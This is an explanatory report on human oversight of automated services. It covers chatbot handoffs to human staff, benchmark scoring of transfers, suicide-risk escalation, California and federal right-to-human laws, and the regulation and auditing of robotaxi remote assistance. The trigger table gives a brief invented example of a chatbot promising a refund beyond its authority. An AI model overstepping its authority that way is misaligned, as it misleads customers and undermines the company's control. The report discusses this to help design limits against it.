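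A chatbot that stays after the transfer can look up orders or draft replies for the employee. Alibaba tested a version of this in early 2024 (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). Customers who had asked the chatbot for a person reached one of 5,940 fairly new employees, some of whom saw AI-generated suggestions in an extra box. The customer still deals with one person, who decides what to send. If the chatbot can also write to the customer directly, the screen has to show who is writing, or the customer may think an offer from the chatbot came from the employee.

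### What should set off a transfer

Each trigger can fail in two directions. The examples in this table are invented.

| Trigger | A missed transfer | An unnecessary transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | The chatbot answers "Can somebody call me?" with a link to a help page | The customer types "agent" and means a travel agent |
| Repeated failure | The customer rephrases the question, and the software counts each version as new | The customer repeats a question while looking for the order number |
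| A decision beyond the AI's authority | The chatbot promises a refund it may not give | The chatbot passes on a refund within its limit |
| Distress | An upset customer stays polite | The customer swears about the product but is happy with the help |

A customer's explicit request for a person is the easiest trigger for a transfer to detect, and it needs the least judgment because the customer has already decided. A company may still be tempted to make the chatbot try again, because employees are expensive.

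A limit on the chatbot's authority works best as a rule in the refund software, so that the chatbot can't exceed it however persuasive the customer is. Repeated failure and distress are harder to detect because the software has to interpret the conversation, and by the time the evidence is clear, the customer has already had a bad experience.

A designer can also look for difficult requests before anything goes wrong. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), many requests are simple, but a meaningful share involve goals that depend on one another, fallback instructions, confirmations or changes to company records. "Move my flight to Friday, but if that costs over $100, cancel it and keep the hotel" has nearly all of these. A person or more careful software could give such a request an extra check at the start.

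### How benchmarks score a transfer

In tau-bench, the best-known test of customer service agents, a language model plays the customer while the agent follows a company policy and uses the company's tools. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes a task if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information.

This rule largely determines how a transfer affects the score, because a transfer alone doesn't change a booking or an order. An agent fails if it transfers a customer whose booking it should have changed. If the correct outcome is no change, such as when the policy forbids a refund, an agent can pass by either transferring the customer or bluntly refusing. The score therefore penalizes many unnecessary transfers but can't reliably show whether an agent transfers when it should. It also doesn't measure the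 summary, the wait or what the employee does next.

The newer benchmark *MM-tau-p²* (2026) scores escalation more directly. It counts a transfer as correct only when human intervention is absolutely necessary, for example after the agent has tried everything within its control. This standard discourages premature transfers, but it could reward an agent for trying every step with a customer who asked for a person at the start.

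Recent findings also give reason to distrust small differences in scores. *J-tau* (2026), which rebuilt the test in Japanese, reports that tau-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have more than one right answer, and that its method of combining scores overestimates some models. On an unsolvable task, a transfer may be the most sensible action and still count as a failure. *Lost in Simulation* reports that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones, which matters a lot for transfers because they often depend on when a real person loses patience.

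### A randomized experiment at Alibaba

Field experiments avoid that problem. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 Taobao support workers into two groups. Software marked some incoming chats as standard enough for an AI agent to handle. One group supervised the agent on those chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other group handled every chat. The data cover 680,676 chats, including chats from the two weeks before the agent started.

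Wang and colleagues found that the agent cut the average duration of chats that the software marked as suitable for AI by 16.8%. Customers returned with the same issue within seven days about as often as before, so the agent probably resolved roughly as many problems. But ratings for these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Workers with an AI agent gave more attention to their other chats, which made up 94% of the total, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Overall ratings did not change significantly.

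Humans took control of 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent handled under supervision. The next table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that workers in the other group handled alone.

| What happened | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44% | 19% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
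| Software detected frustration or doubt | 9% | 41% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| The worker stepped in before the software did | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | No significant change | 0.86 lower |

Chatbots are commonly judged by counting every conversation that ends without a human as a success, which can be misleading. The chats in the last row all succeeded by that measure, yet customers rated them almost as badly as the chats in which they had become angry. Weighting each drop in rating by its share of chats suggests that about two thirds of the overall decline came from chats the AI finished alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI's communication style was the cause, since customers did not return more often.

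The frustrated customers had the worst experience. The software usually detected their frustration late in the chat. The workers who took over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other transfers, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as beyond saving, and conclude that workers should step in earlier.

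That advice is sensible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the groups, but not chats to the rows. A chat is in the second row because its customer became upset, and some of those customers would have been upset with a human too. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but that can't fully account for a bad mood that developed later. Pay may also have affected the results. Workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats but apparently only a flat rate on the ones suitable for AI, so they had little financial reason to win back an angry customer.

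The overall drop of 0.41 points doesn't have this selection problem, but only 17% of chats received a rating. The figure may also be out of date, because AI agents have improved a great deal since 2024. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, probably too soon for the results to have influenced the decision.

Wang and colleagues also ask whether a company should have a separate team supervise the AI. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had already frustrated and could lose touch with ordinary problems, the same loss of practice Bainbridge described in process plants.

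### Companies that restored human staff

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but it reversed the decision the next month. The bank told Information Age, in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologized to the employees, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payout.

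Commonwealth Bank said its bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Lee in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union said management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months.

Both sides could be right, because demand could grow by more than the 2,000 calls a week the bot answers. But even without growth, 2,000 calls a week hardly justified cutting 45 jobs, since that is about nine calls per employee per working day. If a call takes ten minutes (an assumption), the bot saved about 333 hours a week, the work of nine or ten full-time employees before breaks and idle time. The remaining calls may also be longer, because a bot takes the easy ones first.

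Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also started recruiting human service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs, according to Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants …*. Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common such reversals are. Companies that are content with their cuts have no reason to announce it, so these two cases don't show how often companies cut too far.

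### Signs of suicide risk

Deciding whether to bring in a human is hardest when the user may be suicidal. A missed case can end in death, while a false alarm can reveal something very private or lead to a frightening call to a relative. The user may also have chosen a chatbot because they did not want to tell anyone.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one provider's procedure. An adult user can name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If software then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, the following happens:

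1. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
2. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
3. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in.

The message gives the general reason but no quotations or transcript. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts. ChatGPT also points users to crisis lines and emergency services, which matters because an hour is too long to wait in an immediate emergency. In the procedure OpenAI describes, no employee joins the conversation, so the handoff is to a friend or relative rather than to staff.

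The person loses more privacy than the short message suggests, because strangers at the company review the case before the contact hears anything, but their review stops many false alarms. OpenAI admits that a notification may not reflect what the person is going through, but its announcement gives no rate of missed cases or false alarms.

Both are hard to avoid. Suppose, for example, that 100 of every million conversations involve a serious risk. The software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Reviewers then confirm 90% of the real cases they see and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false alarms.

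| Stage | Serious risk | No serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| The software flags | 90 | About 1,000 |
| The contact receives a message | 81 | About 50 |

Without the reviewers, about 92% of messages would be false alarms. The reviewers reduce that share to 38%, but they also dismiss nine real cases, bringing the total missed to 19 people. Because serious risk is rare, even software that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand produces mostly false alarms. The example assumes that every user has named a contact, which the most isolated people may be unable to do.

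The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which regulates companion chatbots, requires much less than this. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline, but the law doesn't require a human to read the conversation or contact anyone. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

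From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean more people in danger, better detection or more false alarms, and because it leaves out the people the software missed.

The law exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it does not protect someone who tells a bank's chatbot that their debts make them want to die. A bank that already transfers angry customers could easily transfer that person to trained staff.

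A second California law, SB 1119, goes further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and that OpenAI supported the law. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes a narrower duty that applies when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the operator knows the child has harmed themselves. The narrower wording should mean fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Alerting a parent could also make things worse for a child who is in danger at home.

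According to CalMatters (2026), SB 1119 also requires independent audits, and from July 2027 operators must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it. Auditors could check a sample of conversations that the software did not flag, which is the only direct way to estimate how many cases it misses. However, more people would then read private conversations.

Ending the chat is not a safe fallback either. In April 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a bill on "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots (analyzed in *AB 1988 (Pellerin)*, 2026). A pause might break a harmful exchange, but it could also leave someone alone in a crisis if no person is available to take over.

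### Rights to reach a human

California has enacted the broadest of the rights covered here. AB 1609 became law on September 28, 2026, and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses must let customers contact a human during regular business hours, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes of a request or schedule an appointment. They may not present a chatbot as human. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

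Lawmakers weakened the bill considerably before it passed. An early version required human support within five minutes. They raised the limit to 15 minutes, then changed the requirement to a good-faith effort and added the appointment option. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, had objected in June that the rules would be costly and might reduce the quality of service. The law also suspends its requirements in emergencies and unforeseen circumstances, when a company's queue is likely to be longest. It exempts services that offer a free option, so it would not cover many social networks.

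A right to reach a person doesn't guarantee that the person can help. At Alibaba, workers and the AI agent followed the same standard procedures. An employee with no more authority than the chatbot can refuse more sympathetically, but can't approve the $600 that the customer with the dented washing machine needs.

California also has a narrower law for food delivery, which Newsom signed in October 2025. Customer Experience Dive reports that delivery platforms must promptly connect customers to a human if automation can't resolve their problem. A platform may therefore have customers try the chatbot first.

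There is no equivalent federal law, only proposals. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The House version would require companies that use AI for customer service to disclose it and offer an immediate transfer to a human in the United States, according to Congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. This is much stricter than California's 15-minute limit, and few companies could meet it without keeping many staff idle. Another federal bill, summarized by the privacy group EPIC, would give customers a right to request a transfer and stop companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant. The warrant rule could matter to people who discuss suicide with a chatbot and fear that the police will read the conversation.

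In the European Union, a company can't make a chatbot its only contact channel, but consumers using a chatbot have no right that applies in every sector to demand a human, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. A company could therefore comply by offering an email address that someone answers days later. The European Commission could add a right to human contact in its planned Digital Fairness Act. It had scheduled the proposal for the third quarter of 2026 but had not made clear whether it would include such a right.

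## Checking that oversight works: measures, audits and law

A law can guarantee that a person answers a request for help, but not that the answer is quick or correct. Checking the speed and accuracy of answers requires data that robotaxi companies mostly keep private.

### What an outsider would need to know

Seven measures would together give a fair picture of a fleet's remote assistance.

| Measure | What it would show | What is public |
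|---|---|---|
| Answered requests per mile | How much work the cars leave to people | None of the seven companies publishes it. For Waymo, California data show 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles |
| Response times, including the slowest 1% | Whether help still comes when staff are busy | Waymo gives only an average: "a matter of seconds" |
| Wrong-answer rate | How often staff mislead a car | No figures |
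| Rejected advice | How often a car refuses an answer | No figures |
| Stoppages | How often a car can't proceed without outside help | The California Public Utilities Commission collects data on them |
| Immobilizations | How often someone has to fetch or drive a car | Companies must report them to the California DMV |
| Missed requests | How often a car should have asked for help but didn't | No figures |

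An average response time doesn't show the slowest answers, which matter most to the people stuck behind a car. Suppose 99 of 100 requests get an answer in 5 seconds and the last one waits 10 minutes. The average is about 11 seconds, which could still be called "a matter of seconds". If 1% of Waymo's assisted stops in California involved such a wait, that would be about 18 a day.

The result also depends on which requests a company counts. In most cases, Waymo's cars resolve the problem before anyone answers. If the company leaves those requests out, its figures will omit a car that waits nine minutes and then drives on by itself. A fair count would include the waiting time of every request, answered or not.

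The wrong-answer rate and the rejection rate are most useful together. A car that refuses 5% of the advice it gets may be catching mistakes, or it may be ignoring good answers. What matters to the public is the share of answers that are wrong and that the car accepts anyway:

wrong answers accepted = wrong-answer rate × (1 − share of wrong answers the car rejects)

If staff are wrong 1% of the time and the car rejects 90% of their mistakes, the car accepts a wrong answer 0.1% of the time. That would be about 160 wrong answers in a quarter with as many assisted stops as Waymo had in California. If the car couldn't check the answers, it would accept about 1,600 wrong ones.

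Companies already have some of the data for this calculation. Tesla wrote in its letter to Markey that trained staff audit randomly chosen help requests and judge whether the operator took the correct actions, which nearly gives a wrong-answer rate. May Mobility regularly searches its records for sessions that its staff could have handled better. This is useful for training but can't give an error rate, because the company picks the sessions for their problems. Waymo checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. It could publish those results, though they would not cover a wrong answer about a school bus's lights.

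Missed requests are the hardest to count because the car creates no record when it fails to request help. Random checks would find very few. If Waymo's cars missed one request every 10,000 miles (an invented rate), they would have missed about 3,300 in California in the third quarter of 2026. A reviewer who watched 1,000 randomly chosen miles would have about a 10% chance of seeing one.

A company could narrow the search by starting with crashes, traffic violations and riders' complaints. It could also run slower, more careful software over recorded trips to find scenes the car misread. Hard braking is another clue, and California now requires companies to report it for test vehicles on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, along with the type of object the car reacted to, if it recognized one. These methods would find more missed requests, but they can't give a reliable total, since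 a car can misread a scene without braking hard or breaking a law.

### Why the companies keep their figures private

Markey asked how often remote staff step in, per mile or per trip. Five of the seven companies gave some reason for withholding the number:

- Waymo wrote that competitors would learn about its engineering progress, its plans for growth and its customer service.
- May Mobility also cited competition. It added that its rate keeps changing as its technology improves, so past figures say little about the future.
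- Tesla referred in general terms to trade secrets.
- Nuro wrote that a detailed public reply could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information.
- Interiano wrote that the frequency "varies", called details of Aurora's remote operations commercially sensitive, and offered a private briefing.

Motional and Zoox gave no reason.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public should know how much companies' cars rely on people, because the companies make bold claims about safety and autonomy. It is especially concerned by Tesla's silence because Tesla's staff can drive the cars and the company has sold a system that needs constant human supervision as "Full Self-Driving".

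Publishing detailed figures could plausibly harm a company competitively, because a breakdown by city and type of request would show rivals which situations its software can't handle. A single annual rate would reveal much less, and anyone can already calculate an approximate one for Waymo from California's data. Markey's argument also has a weakness, because a car that often requests help may be safer than one that proceeds without it when its software is uncertain.

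Markey's office also sees the fact that the cars pull over when they lose their connection as a sign that they depend on remote staff, but Motional says it stops its cars "out of an abundance of caution". A car that pulls over may need people to finish its trip, but if it can reach a safe place by itself, it doesn't necessarily need them to avoid a crash.

The senator has a stronger case on another request, for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential on February 17, 2026, five weeks after one of its assistants had wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus. The NTSB made that error public two weeks after Waymo's reply. Tesla did not respond to the request in its letter of March 26. By then two of its cars had crashed while being driven remotely, and the public did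 not learn the details until May.

These events would reveal little about a company's engineering plans, and a rival could learn from them how to prevent the same mistake. A company could reasonably object that "near miss" has no fixed meaning, in which case it could report a narrower set of events, such as collisions and traffic violations that followed a remote assistant's answer.

Some of the companies seem open to confidential disclosure. Waymo objected to putting the data, without legal protection, in a letter that might become public, and Tesla offered to discuss other channels. A regulator could collect the data under legal protection and publish totals. An independent auditor could also check the data.

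### What the audit of Waymo can establish

Waymo has already had one independent audit, the 2025 check by TÜV SÜD against the industry's best-practice guide. Waymo's letter describes what the audit covered:

- how Waymo trains its assistants and puts the training into practice
- whether their work counts as remote assistance or as remote driving
- cybersecurity
- training and daily operations at one facility, which the auditors watched for several days

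Waymo reports that its policies and practices followed the guide and that, to its knowledge, no other company has had such an audit. An audit is better evidence than a company's description of itself because an outsider who sees the tools in use can notice, for example, whether staff have a way to steer the cars.

However, the audit provides little evidence about how often assistants are wrong. An auditor can confirm that every assistant holds the right certificate without learning how many of their answers were mistaken. An auditor who spends a few days at one of Waymo's four centers is also unlikely to see a rare error like the one in Austin, which happened in January 2026, after the audit. That error doesn't show that TÜV SÜD did poor work, because a company can follow a sound procedure and still make mistakes. The guide also treats remote assistance as not safety-critical, which gives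 an auditor less reason to look for dangerous answers.

An audit could measure the error rate directly. The auditor would draw answers at random from the company's logs and have experts judge each one. The experts would have more time than the assistant had, and they could watch the video of what happened next.

The number of answers to check depends on the error rate the company wants to rule out. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. An auditor who checks 3,000 answers and finds no mistakes can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At five minutes per answer, this would take one person 250 hours, or about six weeks. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take ten times as long.

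The auditor should sample each type of question separately. Thousands of correct answers about traffic cones would not show whether answers about school buses are correct, and a random sample of all requests might include none about school buses.

### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Error rates would also help settle a dispute about where remote staff should work. About half of Waymo's assistants are in two cities in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. Markey's office calls this risky, citing slower connections, unfamiliar traffic rules and foreign law.

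Waymo replied that the route a signal takes through the network matters more than physical distance. Its two US centers are more than 1,000 miles apart, yet their connections to the cars are equally fast. Markey's office answered with Waymo's own figures, which do show a longer delay from abroad. However, the extra tenth of a second hardly matters when remote staff are giving a car advice.

The argument about traffic rules is more serious. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines have Philippine driver's licenses, not US ones. Markey's office objects that a foreign license doesn't show that someone knows US roads. Waymo says it trains these assistants on local road rules, checks their licenses continuously, and requires clean driving records and upper-intermediate English.

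A US license is also fairly weak evidence that an assistant knows the relevant rules. Each state issues its own licenses and writes its own traffic laws, but an assistant in Michigan may have to interpret a street in Texas, as happened with the school bus. Markey's office also notes that a few of Motional's assistants have no license because of a physical disability, and distinguishes this from Waymo's policy. Testing assistants on the rules of each city they serve would address the concern more directly than requiring any driver's license.

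Waymo's least complete answer is on foreign law. Markey's office warns that overseas centers may fall under foreign laws instead of US rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Waymo says it uses encrypted connections, company-managed computers and hardware-based login, and bans personal devices. These safeguards make leaks and intrusions less likely, but they don't determine which government could demand access to video of American streets, or what Waymo's local contractors would have to do if one did.

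Waymo spreads its staff across centers so that one can take over if another fails, and so that the company has coverage at all hours as it expands to other countries.

Waymo logs every interaction, so it could compare how often each center gives wrong answers. It would have to compare the same types of request, because the US centers take the hardest cases and could otherwise look worse. If the rates were similar, the main argument against using overseas staff would concern foreign law. If the Philippine centers made more mistakes, Waymo would need to change their training or their tasks.

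California's rules require a "valid driver's license", and the California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that the DMV has confirmed that a foreign license counts.

### What California requires of remote staff

The rules California adopted in April 2026 set different standards for people who drive remotely and people who only advise. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the requirements, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies them to commercial fleets.

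| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual DMV permit | Required | Not required |
| Driver's license | Valid for at least the past three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drunk-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Certificate for each type of task | Certificate for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |
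| Working hours | Legal limits for heavy trucks only | No limit |

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department aligned its definitions of both roles with the J3016 standard after companies objected to an earlier draft. How the DMV classifies a job determines whether the person doing it needs a permit. Tesla's operators would need individual permits to drive cars remotely in California. If the DMV decided that Waymo's 2 mph movement tool was remote driving, the employees who use it there would need permits too.

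The lighter standard for assistants makes sense if the car catches their mistakes. It is harder to defend for questions where the car has to rely on the answer. Fatigue can cause a wrong answer about a school bus as easily as it can cause a steering error, yet the rules would let an assistant work a 12-hour night shift like Aurora's without a fatigue assessment.

Both kinds of remote staff must be able to immobilize a car, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. They must also be able to move the car as an emergency official directs or let the official move it. Even a company whose staff otherwise only advise must therefore give them a command that the car must carry out. This is sensible, since a firefighter can't wait while the software evaluates a suggestion to stop. But a mistaken stop on a freeway could cause a crash, so companies should review stop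 commands as closely as they review advice.

Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the officials phone or use the car's voice link, and the person answering must understand the car's situation. Within two minutes of receiving an official's message, a company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area.

Ordinary requests from cars have no such limit. A company has to explain how it assigns these requests and how it decides how many assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum number. Companies can therefore use fewer assistants as their software improves. It also means the DMV has to judge from a description whether a company could cope with another blackout.

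The DMV may get much of the information that Markey could not. A company that applies for a driverless permit must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover what triggers a request for help, how long responses take, what the assistant can see, and the average and maximum delay of the connection. The company must also describe how it tested that its operations can tolerate those delays.

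The public may see much less, because companies can black out confidential business information if they justify each redaction, and the state's public records law may then give access only to the redacted version. The rules also don't require companies to report a wrong-answer rate, so the DMV would have to request it separately.

### What the new reports count

Before 2026, California required yearly reports of *disengagements*, in which a test vehicle's automated mode switched off or a test driver took over. The DMV dropped the reports because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. They were also a poor measure of remote assistance, because a car that asks for advice stays in automated mode.

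Companies now report immobilizations instead, along with miles driven and certain system failures. An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. Each report gives the location, the road's speed limit, how long the car was stopped, and what people tried before they moved it. It also records whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks, or was within 50 meters of another immobilized car from the same company.

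The requirement took effect 120 days after the rules did, or in late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day they were approved. Test fleets report every month. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, commercial fleets must report immobilizations too, whereas disengagement reports covered only test vehicles. This is an improvement, because the DMV previously learned of stuck cars from news reports and social media.

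The definition leaves out most of the delays that robotaxis cause. Nearly all of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco blackout would not have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. A car that blocks a lane for 40 minutes and then drives on with an assistant's advice is not immobilized under the rules. The reporting form is somewhat confusing on this point, because it lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way a car might have left the lane. Some companies might report such cases and others might not, which would make their totals hard to compare.

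The Public Utilities Commission's data on stoppages fill part of this gap. The DMV's rules leave the commission's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech. Anyone who wants complete data for California therefore has to combine figures from two agencies that define a stuck car differently.

The crash rules have another gap, in the data companies must keep. Test vehicles must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. This requirement doesn't cover the time after the impact, when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, or what remote staff saw on their screens. The DMV can ask for more information about a crash, but it can only get what the company has kept.

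### From a violation to a consequence

Since July 1, 2026, police in California have been able to issue a *notice of noncompliance* to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. An officer who issues the notice without stopping the car also sends a copy to the DMV, but after a traffic stop the DMV depends on the company to forward the notice.

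A notice records the violation, the time and place, the license plate, and whether the automated driving system was on, but it doesn't have to record whether a remote assistant was involved. If the school bus incident had happened in California, the notice could have looked the same as one for a software error that involved no assistant. The DMV can demand more data after a notice, and it should routinely ask for the request the car sent and the assistant's reply.

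The notices carry no set penalty. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket and can lose their license for repeated violations. For a robotaxi company, the DMV decides the consequence.

Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The DMV can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller service area or shorter hours, or require a safety driver. It can keep a restriction in place until the company shows that it has dealt with the problem, and it can impose restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

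These powers suit problems with remote assistance well. If a company's remote assistants responded too slowly on busy evenings, the DMV could limit how many cars it runs at those hours without shutting down the service. To do so, the DMV would need regular data on response times, which the monthly reports for test fleets don't include.

In the spring of 2026, Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Federal regulators can still set conditions in individual cases. Zoox, for example, operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements. NHTSA could require future exemption holders to also report response times and wrong answers, but this would not cover companies whose vehicles don't need an exemption.
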